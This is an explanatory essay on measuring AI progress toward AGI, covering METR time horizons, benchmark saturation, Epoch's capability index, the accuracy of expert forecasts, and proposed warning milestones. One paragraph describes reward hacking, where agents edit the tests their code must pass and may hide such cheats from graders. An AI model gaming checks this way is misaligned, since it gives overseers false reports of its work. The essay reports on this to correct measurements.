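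When there are too few hard tasks, the result also depends on how analysts fit the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one fitting mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, an independent study, gives a more extreme example. It estimates a separate and much shorter horizon, for when the model must answer without writing out its reasoning. The first result was 150 minutes, but most of the available tasks were too short to show where the model starts to fail. Adding ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, and assuming the model would fail them all, lowered the estimate to 19 minutes.

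Changing the tasks can change the estimate just as much. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of machine learning problems, reports a horizon of about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure. Astra's working week is also more than three times the 12 hours that Huxiu gave for the same model.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the doubling time less than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in these human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error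 grew with the length of the task. That could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

Cheating is another source of error. A program marks the work, and an agent may satisfy that program without doing the task, for example by editing the test that its code has to pass. METR searches for these "reward hacks" with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. Suppose a model appears to succeed at half of its attempts on ten-hour tasks, but a fifth of those successes are cheats that nobody caught. Its real success rate is then 40%, and on a curve as steep as GPT-5's, its horizon is about six hours instead of ten. Undetected cheating could also distort the trend if newer models cheat more often or hide it better.

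### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

A percentage score avoids some of these problems because its maximum is known, but reaching that maximum does little to show how far away AGI still is. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, solving the last problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

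Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. The table divides the range from 5% to 97.6% into five steps that represent equal gains in ability if the curve is logistic.

| Steps of ability | Score | Gain from last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | – |
| 1 | 17% | 12 points |
| 2 | 43% | 26 points |
| 3 | 74% | 31 points |
| 4 | 92% | 18 points |
| 5 | 97.6% | 6 points |

Every step was the same size, but to someone who watched only the score, progress would seem to start slowly, speed up, and then nearly stop. A sixth step would raise the score by less than two points, and a model ten steps ahead would score almost the same as one six steps ahead. A similar problem occurs at the bottom of the curve, where a poor model and a hopeless one both score zero.

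The score doesn't measure the distance to expert mathematics. The best model's score of about 5% in July 2025 didn't help to predict when models would reach that level. Nor does a score of 97.6% mean that only 2.4% of mathematics is left, because people chose the problems and could only choose ones whose answers they could check.

### Joining the benchmarks together

Because each benchmark works only in the middle of its curve, Epoch AI combines many of them in an index that continues after individual tests have saturated. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They give every model a single number for capability, *C*. Every benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*, which says how quickly scores rise once models become good enough. The expected score is then:

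score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

The benchmarks can be put on one scale because some models have taken more than one. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a new model scores 50% on a hard test, and neither has taken the other's test. A third model has taken both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 0.2, the third model's 50% puts its capability level with the hard test's difficulty, and its 88% puts it 10 points above the easy test's. The new model is therefore 10 points ahead of the old one. Ho and colleagues did this for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks at once, using a computer to find the numbers that best fit all the scores.

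Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the index (ECI) uses an arbitrary scale with equal divisions, fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score means nothing on its own, so GPT-5 is not "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scale has no maximum. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

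That rule of thumb lets people estimate horizons that METR has not measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such estimates with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80% success, OpenAI's models managed tasks of about 16 minutes and Google's about nine, while the horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

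Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can do a day of someone's job. It is weaker as evidence against METR's measurements, because the long horizons are extrapolations from another index. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. METR had also said it expected horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and a factor of 40 is within that range. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the benchmark trend will become a steadily worse guide to real work.

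A more basic criticism is that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how far apart they are. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a small increase in score could reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that going from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as going from 100 to 110. But this equal spacing comes from the choice of a logistic curve. If the upper half of the scale were stretched and the curves adjusted to match, the model would predict exactly the same benchmark scores, but progress that was linear on the original scale would accelerate on the new one.

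This matters because people use the index mainly to judge the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate would be better supported if several unrelated measures showed a speedup at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speedup in three measures, but all three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

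### Which value would be AGI?

Optimists have used METR's chart to claim that AGI is close, and people worried about AI have used it to claim that disaster is near. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that the chart measures neither. It has no line marked "AGI". Fusion researchers could mark their goal on their own charts because Lawson had derived it from physics. No theory establishes how long a task an AI must be able to finish to count as generally intelligent.

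The answer depends heavily on the task length chosen as the threshold for AGI. A year of work, about 2,000 hours, seems a natural choice, and so does a 40-year career. Cotra suggests that a much shorter threshold could be enough, because very long tasks may be made up of shorter ones. A team can't usefully divide the debugging of a single fault, but it can divide a month's work, and it almost always divides a project that takes years. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of any size, with some planning the work and others carrying out the pieces.

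Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. The approach also requires reliability. If a model's success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's does, it would need a 50% horizon of about 440 hours to have an 80% chance of finishing an 80-hour task. The table shows how long it would take to reach each threshold from a horizon of 40 hours, at the doubling time in the latest update and at METR's original one.

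| Threshold (50% horizon) | Doublings needed | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 hours, if long projects divide well | 3.5 | 12 | 24 |
| A year of work, 2,000 hours | 5.6 | 20 | 40 |
| A career, 80,000 hours | 11 | 39 | 77 |

The longest wait in the table is more than six times the shortest, and even that range assumes a smooth trend. The figures also cover only software and similar tasks with checkable answers, so a model could exceed 80,000 hours on such tasks and still be unable to design a test that METR's researchers would want to use.

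The obvious threshold for AGI on the ECI would be a human score. Epoch AI could in principle find one by giving people the same benchmarks, but the score would depend on which people it chose. An ordinary adult would get almost nothing on FrontierMath and not much on graduate-level science, so would probably rank below models that hardly anyone considers AGI. A team with an expert for every benchmark would rank far higher, but no member could match the team's score alone, and we don't usually say that the members lack general intelligence.

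## How well have people predicted when AI would pass its milestones?

Nobody can grade a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast date passes, and most of those dates are still years away. But since 2016, researchers and skilled forecasters have also predicted when AI would pass dozens of smaller milestones, and it has now passed enough of them that we can judge how accurate those forecasts were.

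### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The first two surveys went to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences; 352 answered in 2016 and 738 in 2022. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals and offered everyone $50, and 2,778 people answered. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the last two surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

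The researchers gave dates by which tasks would be "feasible", meaning one of the best-resourced labs could do them within a year if it chose to. Many of the tasks are demanding when read in full. For example, a program must beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played, perhaps 50,000 in a lifetime. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself. Outsiders can't see what a lab could do if it tried, so people who grade the forecasts look for the first public success, which may come after the task became feasible.

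### How the forecasts looked in 2023

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts in 2023 by comparing the median forecast for each of 32 tasks with the year AI first did it. Six milestones had come earlier than predicted and six were late or overdue, so the panel's forecasts didn't seem consistently too early or too late. The researchers had been 90% sure of only one of the overdue milestones, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. They had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did so that year.

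The even split is less impressive than it looks. Fifteen of the 32 forecasts were for 2026, ten years ahead, and all six milestones reached early were in that group. A grader in 2023 could mark a 2026 forecast as too late or still open, but not yet as too early. Ten years is also a round number people give when they think a task is hard but possible.

A *Brier score* takes account of how confident forecasters were by averaging (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In early 2023 the 2016 forecasts scored about 0.21, only a little better than that. They would have scored 0.26 if the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times as soon. Shuffling the dates among the tasks gave 0.31, so the researchers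 knew something about which tasks were harder.

These scores depend on judgement calls. Alexander counted the history essay as done, but one high school teacher who marked two of ChatGPT's history essays gave neither more than 9 out of 20.

In 2022 AI Impacts asked a mostly new panel about the same 32 tasks, and this panel did much worse. When Alexander graded its forecasts a year later, all nine milestones reached by then had come sooner than predicted. For eight of the nine, the researchers had thought there was less than a 10% chance of success so early.

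Some of the nine had already happened. A program called Pluribus had beaten poker champions in 2019, yet the 2022 panel expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. The researchers may have misread the question because they assumed nobody would ask about something already done. But that can't explain their forecasts for five tasks that they expected to take between four and ten years, and that ChatGPT accomplished about three months after the survey. They were also poor at predicting which tasks would come first. The correlation between the predicted order and what AI achieved was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 would mean the predictions were no help.

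Alexander suspects that many researchers chose a waiting time that sounded reasonable, whatever the year. Between 2016 and 2022, their forecasts would have moved six years later if they had always said "ten years", and not at all if they had kept to their original dates. The median forecast moved three years later, halfway between the two. If he is right, the 2016 panel looked good partly because AI happened to master the middling tasks after about the round number of years that researchers had guessed.

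### Mathematics came decades early

The 2016 panel looks much worse now, because its longest forecasts included two of the milestones in mathematics.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 2051 | 2027 | Done in 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Largely done in 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem | Not asked | Not asked (2050 in the 2023 survey) | Done in 2026 |

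In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human entrant had scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so the solutions might have leaked into the training data. But leaks can't explain AI's general strength at such contests, because in July 2026 several AI systems got full marks on the new problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

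The theorem milestone is harder to judge. The Fields medallists who complained in September 2026 about AI companies' use of mathematics still accepted that language models can solve major open problems in many fields. Top journals would normally publish such solutions.

The survey's full wording requires an AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", and also to come up with the theorems. Mathematicians had already posed the open problems, so solving them does not show that an AI can come up with good theorems.

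AI Impacts added the open-problem milestone in 2023. To meet it, an AI given a list of long-standing problems must solve one without further human input. VentureBeat reported that researchers expected this to take 27 years, five years longer than for publishable theorems. According to Howlett's report on the medallists' declaration, AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics in early September 2026. That was more than twenty years before the forecast date.

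The 2016 panel gave AI a 10% chance of proving publishable theorems by 2026, so success this year would be unlikely by their estimate, but not ruled out. The Putnam result was more surprising, because the panel had not given it even a 10% chance until 2031. The 2022 panel forecast the Putnam result well, missing by about two years. But the arrival of ChatGPT did not make researchers expect publishable theorems sooner. When Grace and colleagues compared people who had answered the same form of the question in 2022 and 2023, the average expected wait was almost identical.

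Several of the milestones still unmet need a body. The 2023 panel expected that in 17 years a robot could install the wiring in a new house from a one-sentence instruction. No robot seems close to doing that, given how badly robots still cope with ordinary homes. AI also hasn't fully taken over any of the four occupations in the surveys (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). OpenAI's own agents, for example, still needed human help on many of their longer research tasks.

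### Experts, superforecasters and the Olympiad

AI researchers may be the wrong people to ask, since their skill is in building systems, not estimating probabilities. A 2022 tournament compared subject experts with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting many kinds of events. The 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and the answers to 38 are now known.

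The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
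| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but that greatly overstates the experts' lead, because the same advances in language models drove all four.

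Across all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group did better than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that continued the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The superforecasters' habit of expecting little change probably helped them on most such questions but hurt them on AI. Taking the median of people's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

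The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, however, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured only a small fraction of what either group had predicted.

### Forecasting one year ahead

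One-year forecasts have been more accurate, at least for benchmarks. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results. Most respondents had some experience in AI, but few had more than five years, and half expected AI to be better than people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
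|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath. They had some help from OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model while the survey was open. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath, already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025, and people who answered after the announcement gave much higher figures. For Cybench, however, the survey's organisers gave respondents an outdated starting score of 35%, when the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%.

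Effects outside the laboratory were harder to predict. The respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The starting figure was again out of date, which explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that respondents had less good data from which to extrapolate these effects.

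Even a forecast based on a good trend can go out of date before the survey closes. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel about METR's time horizons at 80% success. The record then was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That result alone accounted for more than four fifths of the increase the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

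The experts also thought AI would not manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success until 2030. Superforecasters, who this time expected faster progress than the experts, said 2028. If the 80% horizon doubled every seven months, which was METR's original estimate for the 50% horizon, it would go from 1.5 hours to eight by about September 2027. The experts were therefore expecting progress to slow down.

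### Rodney Brooks's predictions

Most of these surveys combine the answers of people who never have to defend them. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubts that AGI is one idea away, published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. They cover self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, found that his predictions had held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers had thought them very pessimistic in 2018. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, updated the record to the middle of the year. The table gives a selection.

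| Prediction | Brooks's date | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers agree on AI's "next big thing" after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
| A robot finds its way around almost any US home in a demonstration | Not before 2026 | Not done |
| A robot helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one |
| Driverless taxis operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo aiming for about ten |
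| A spacecraft lands cargo on Mars for a later crew | Not before 2026 | Not done |
| People on Mars use that cargo | Not before 2032 | Brooks now thinks 2032 "wildly optimistic" |

Brooks's record is good, but the way he worded his predictions makes it look better than it is. "Not before 2026" is correct if cargo lands on Mars in 2027, in 2060 or never. Only an early success could have proved him wrong, so the scorecard mainly shows whether he was right to resist other people's optimism. He was right to resist it. In 2017, for example, Elon Musk was aiming to land cargo on Mars in 2022 and people in 2024. But a forecaster who said "not before 2100" about everything would be even less likely to be proved wrong, and those forecasts wouldn't help anyone make plans.

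Brooks admits that in 2018 he did not foresee that language models would be the next major development in AI. None of his dated predictions concerned mathematics or programming, where AI has progressed fastest.

His successes therefore don't conflict with the survey panels' failures. Robots, Mars rockets and carbon capture have mostly come later than people hoped, while AI's work with text, code and proofs has come sooner. This may be partly because a company can copy a trained model onto thousands of computers at once, but must build, test and repair each robot or rocket. A forecast of AGI that includes physical work has to cover both software, which people have tended to expect too late, and machines, which they have tended to expect too soon.

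### Why the date of AGI depends on the question

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers in two ways when machines would surpass people at everything. Some gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. Since occupations are made up of tasks, full automation should arrive with high-level machine intelligence or soon after. Yet researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116.

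Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which they thought success had a 50% chance, and others for the chance of success by a given year. A consistent person would give the same forecast either way.

| What researchers considered in 2023 | Year of even odds |
|---|---|
| Every task, naming a year for a given probability | 2040 |
| Every task, naming a probability for a given year | 2057 |
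| Every task, both versions combined | 2047 |
| Every occupation, both versions combined | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the 69-year gap, which also appeared in 2016 and 2022. The order of the questions may contribute. Before the question about all occupations, people had to consider four particular jobs and then name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may make total automation harder to imagine. The questions also differed in their assumptions, since only the one about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

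A deeper reason may be that most respondents had no settled view. Only 7.6% had given "a great deal" of thought to when such machines would arrive. Alexander similarly notes that many of these researchers work on narrow problems such as computer vision and may never have considered the question in those terms. Their forecast for all tasks moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT gave them a new reason to think about the question.

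The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, but these dates are easy to misreport. AGI here meant a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The panellists predicted when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, assuming that this would happen before 2100. The median expert thought that assumption 80% likely to hold, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the year of even odds is later than 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute itself had to revise an earlier report after a mistake over a question of this kind.

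Sarma and colleagues caution that differences in wording explain only part of the disagreement about when AGI will come. People who use the same definition, have the same training and employer, and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### Short timelines, long timelines and the same benchmarks

Comparing how well people predict the near future has not yet settled such disagreements. In the survey on 2025, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

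People with shorter timelines tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but they were not consistently more accurate. Some results were above the median forecast, as on Cybench, and others were below it, as on SWE-bench Verified.

Epoch AI also points out that people with long timelines don't necessarily expect benchmark scores to rise slowly. They may instead think the scores are weak evidence of how close AGI is. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, who then expected AGI in about 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Much of their disagreement is over what a high score means. Two such people could make the same correct forecast of next year's scores and have no reason to change their minds about AGI.

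Similarly, participants in the 2022 tournament who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about human extinction by 2100 than those who did badly.

The tournament's next batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence.

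## Can milestones warn that AGI is near, or show that it has arrived?

Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that nothing short of AGI itself will settle such disagreements. Many people hope that an achievement more dramatic than a benchmark score will settle them, and assume that there will then be time to prepare.

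### Smoke under the door

Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in questionnaires while smoke slowly filled the room. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student alone reacted 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10%. Yudkowsky thinks the students were checking whether anyone else looked worried, while trying not to look worried themselves.

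He argues that a fire alarm ends this stand-off by creating *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but people leave anyway because nobody will think them foolish for it. A milestone in AI could be strong evidence that AGI is near and still fail as an alarm if people can argue about what it means.

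Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect experts to keep arguing about whether AGI is near. Even inventors have misjudged their own fields shortly before they succeeded. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also argues that most experts know less than the leading team, yet judge how far away AGI is by what they themselves know how to do.

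The difficulty of the work is also a poor guide to how near AGI is. Engineers on a leading project always find it hard, even as their tools improve, because they are paid to work on hard problems. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one computer science graduate could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

Early successes also mislead people because the first tasks machines do tend to be ones that experts wrongly thought required general intelligence, as happened with chess. Suppose experts believe that each of ten tasks requires general intelligence, and they are wrong about two. A machine will probably do those two first, by some shortcut, and people then learn to give less weight to later successes. That becomes harder to justify as fewer tasks remain, particularly if a single system does the other eight.

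Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader has to work out what a word such as "it" refers to. He took the silence as a sign that the panel's confidence about the distant future did not come from any model of how AI progresses.

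Events since 2017 support part of his argument. He imagined sceptics, just before AGI, still objecting that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI now does both, and experts still disagree about AGI. But he thought people might not feel free to say AGI was ten years away until just before it arrived. By early 2025, half of the respondents to one forecasting survey expected AI to be better than people at every task by 2030. Either AGI is now very close, or people are less embarrassed to predict it than he thought.

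### How people leave a burning building

Katja Grace (2021), the lead author of the AI Impacts survey papers, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but not with his account of fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, volunteers surrounded by actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. People also ignore alarms in airports, hospitals and offices. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store were in its restaurant, where some customers had reportedly been unwilling to leave their meals. If everyone knows that people sometimes ignore alarms, an alarm can't easily create common knowledge that it is time to leave.

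Grace thinks groups usually respond to danger by gradual escalation. For example, someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. The first person to walk out risks looking foolish, but makes it easier for the next person to follow. Fear of embarrassment slows this escalation but doesn't stop it, and may even help by restraining people who panic too easily.

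She also doubts that the original experiment proves as much as it seems to. The students who stayed said they had not thought there was a fire. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. They may have been rationalising, but they may also have reasonably treated other people's calm as evidence that there was no fire.

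Yudkowsky expected people to stay about as uncertain as before until shortly before AGI arrived, while Grace expected evidence and concern to build up. The AI Impacts surveys fit her account better, since after ChatGPT appeared, researchers' forecasts for the automation of every task moved up by 13 years. This shift doesn't show that concern will grow fast enough, and Grace herself says that the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

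Grace's most useful point may be that people build fire alarms and decide how much smoke should set them off. AI has no equivalent because nobody has made one. Grace jokes about installing sirens that would sound in every building when GPT-7 appears, until the authorities have checked that it is safe. A more practical version would be to choose milestones and agree in advance which response each should trigger.

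### Oren Etzioni's canaries

In 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed four "canaries" that would give early warning of human-level AI, as the birds once warned coal miners of bad air. He left out victories at games, because people had done most of the work of framing each game for the machine. He also left out the full Turing test, which a computer passes if a person can't tell it from a human in conversation, because he thought a machine that passed would already have reached human level.

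| Canary | What Etzioni was waiting for | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning problems | AI that decides what to learn, plans how, and collects the data | Agents write code and run experiments, but people choose the goals |
| Self-driving cars | Driving as well as a person, beyond limited services | Paid rides in several cities, with freeway rides suspended |
| AI doctors | Interviewing patients, weighing complications and consulting colleagues, across a doctor's whole range of work | Chat models can do parts of this, but not the whole job |
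| Limited Turing tests | A substantive conversation on a rich topic | Done |

Conversation was the first of Etzioni's "canary" milestones that AI reached. Etzioni had told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa answered, "I don't know that one." Less than three years after his article, ChatGPT came out and could discuss the problem at length. GPT-2 had been an earlier sign of progress. It raised language models' score on Winograd schemas from 63% to 71%, against about 92% for people, according to a comment under *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a paragraph-by-paragraph online reply to his article.

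Etzioni wrote that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. He didn't say how much time, or how many canaries had to collapse. One has collapsed and the condition of the other three is in dispute, so no one can tell from his list whether to act. People can cite the conversations as grounds for worry about AGI, or the freeways as grounds for scepticism. Yudkowsky predicted that early signs of AGI would be open to this kind of dispute.

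A deeper problem, according to the online reply, is that if the canaries really show that human-level AI is close, waiting for them leaves little time for preparation that might take many years. The reply, written as COVID-19 was starting to spread, compares Etzioni's advice to funding disease control only after the first local outbreak.

Two of the canaries, driverless cars and AI doctors, are also likely to give late warnings, because regulators and insurers have to accept them before they can work among the public. The ability may exist long before it is in general use. The delay could have a benefit. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, suggests that developers would have to solve limited versions of AI safety before deploying these systems, though those solutions might not work for AGI.

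### Which abilities unlock the others?

Etzioni chose his canaries by intuition. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a three-step procedure for choosing canaries, based on the idea that some abilities unlock many others.

1. Ask experts what is missing, keeping to what they know. Machine learning researchers describe the limits of methods they use every day, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines seem to lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone to watch for.
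2. Have the experts draw a map of the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow progress on B. They argue about the arrows until they have a shared map.
3. Pick the milestones with many arrows leading out of them, along with any bottleneck that blocks the way to something important.

Suppose a panel of experts draws this small map:

- lasting memory → learning a job by doing it
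- lasting memory → keeping track of a project for months
- lasting memory → remembering what each colleague prefers
- learning a job by doing it → running a research programme
- keeping track of a project for months → running a research programme
- skilled hands → housework in a stranger's home

Lasting memory has three outgoing arrows and leads indirectly to the research programme, so it is the obvious early warning sign. Skilled hands have only one arrow, but the map shows no other route to housework. A plain list of abilities doesn't show these dependencies. Hendrycks and colleagues give memory storage a tenth of the total score, the same as mathematics, although progress on memory might make several other abilities possible.

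The arrows between milestones are still guesses. A panel guided by theories of child development might have drawn an arrow from grasping and crawling to abstract reasoning. It would then have spent years looking for signs of progress in robots, while language models learned to reason without bodies. Developers may also find a way around a bottleneck. For example, a model that writes good notes to itself might keep track of a long project without any lasting memory of its own.

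There is also a trade-off between early and precise warnings. Cremer and Whittlestone's example of an ability that unlocked others is the training of networks with many layers, which led to fast progress in recognising images, translating text and transcribing speech. Researchers had a way to train such networks in the 1980s, but the breakthrough in photo recognition came in 2012. Anyone who had treated the method as a canary would have been right about its importance, but the warning would have come about 25 years before the breakthrough.

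Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that drawing a good map could be as hard as a full research project. They illustrate the method with their own suggestions and did not convene a panel. Their best defence is that scientists already rely on unwritten maps when they choose what to work on, and that others can criticise a map once it is written down. They also want canaries to give the public something specific to debate while it can still influence how people use the technology.

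### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced its research intern milestone, with a date, almost a year ahead. Altman set a later target at the same time, a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said the company would define what the researcher meant "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. This was sensible, because a job is easier to describe than general intelligence.

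OpenAI described the job in more detail as the date approached. In March 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the intern as a system to which people could delegate tasks that would take a person a few days (quoted in MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, 2026). When OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached the goal, it specified that the tasks were "well-defined" and that the system worked "under human direction". Pachocki may have taken both conditions for granted, but they make the milestone easier to meet.

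Most of the evidence in the announcement was about how much OpenAI's researchers used AI agents:

- By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest-using tenth each used more than $7,000.
- Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though the available computing power had also grown.
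- Researchers were posting fewer requests for help in one of the main technical support channels, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions.

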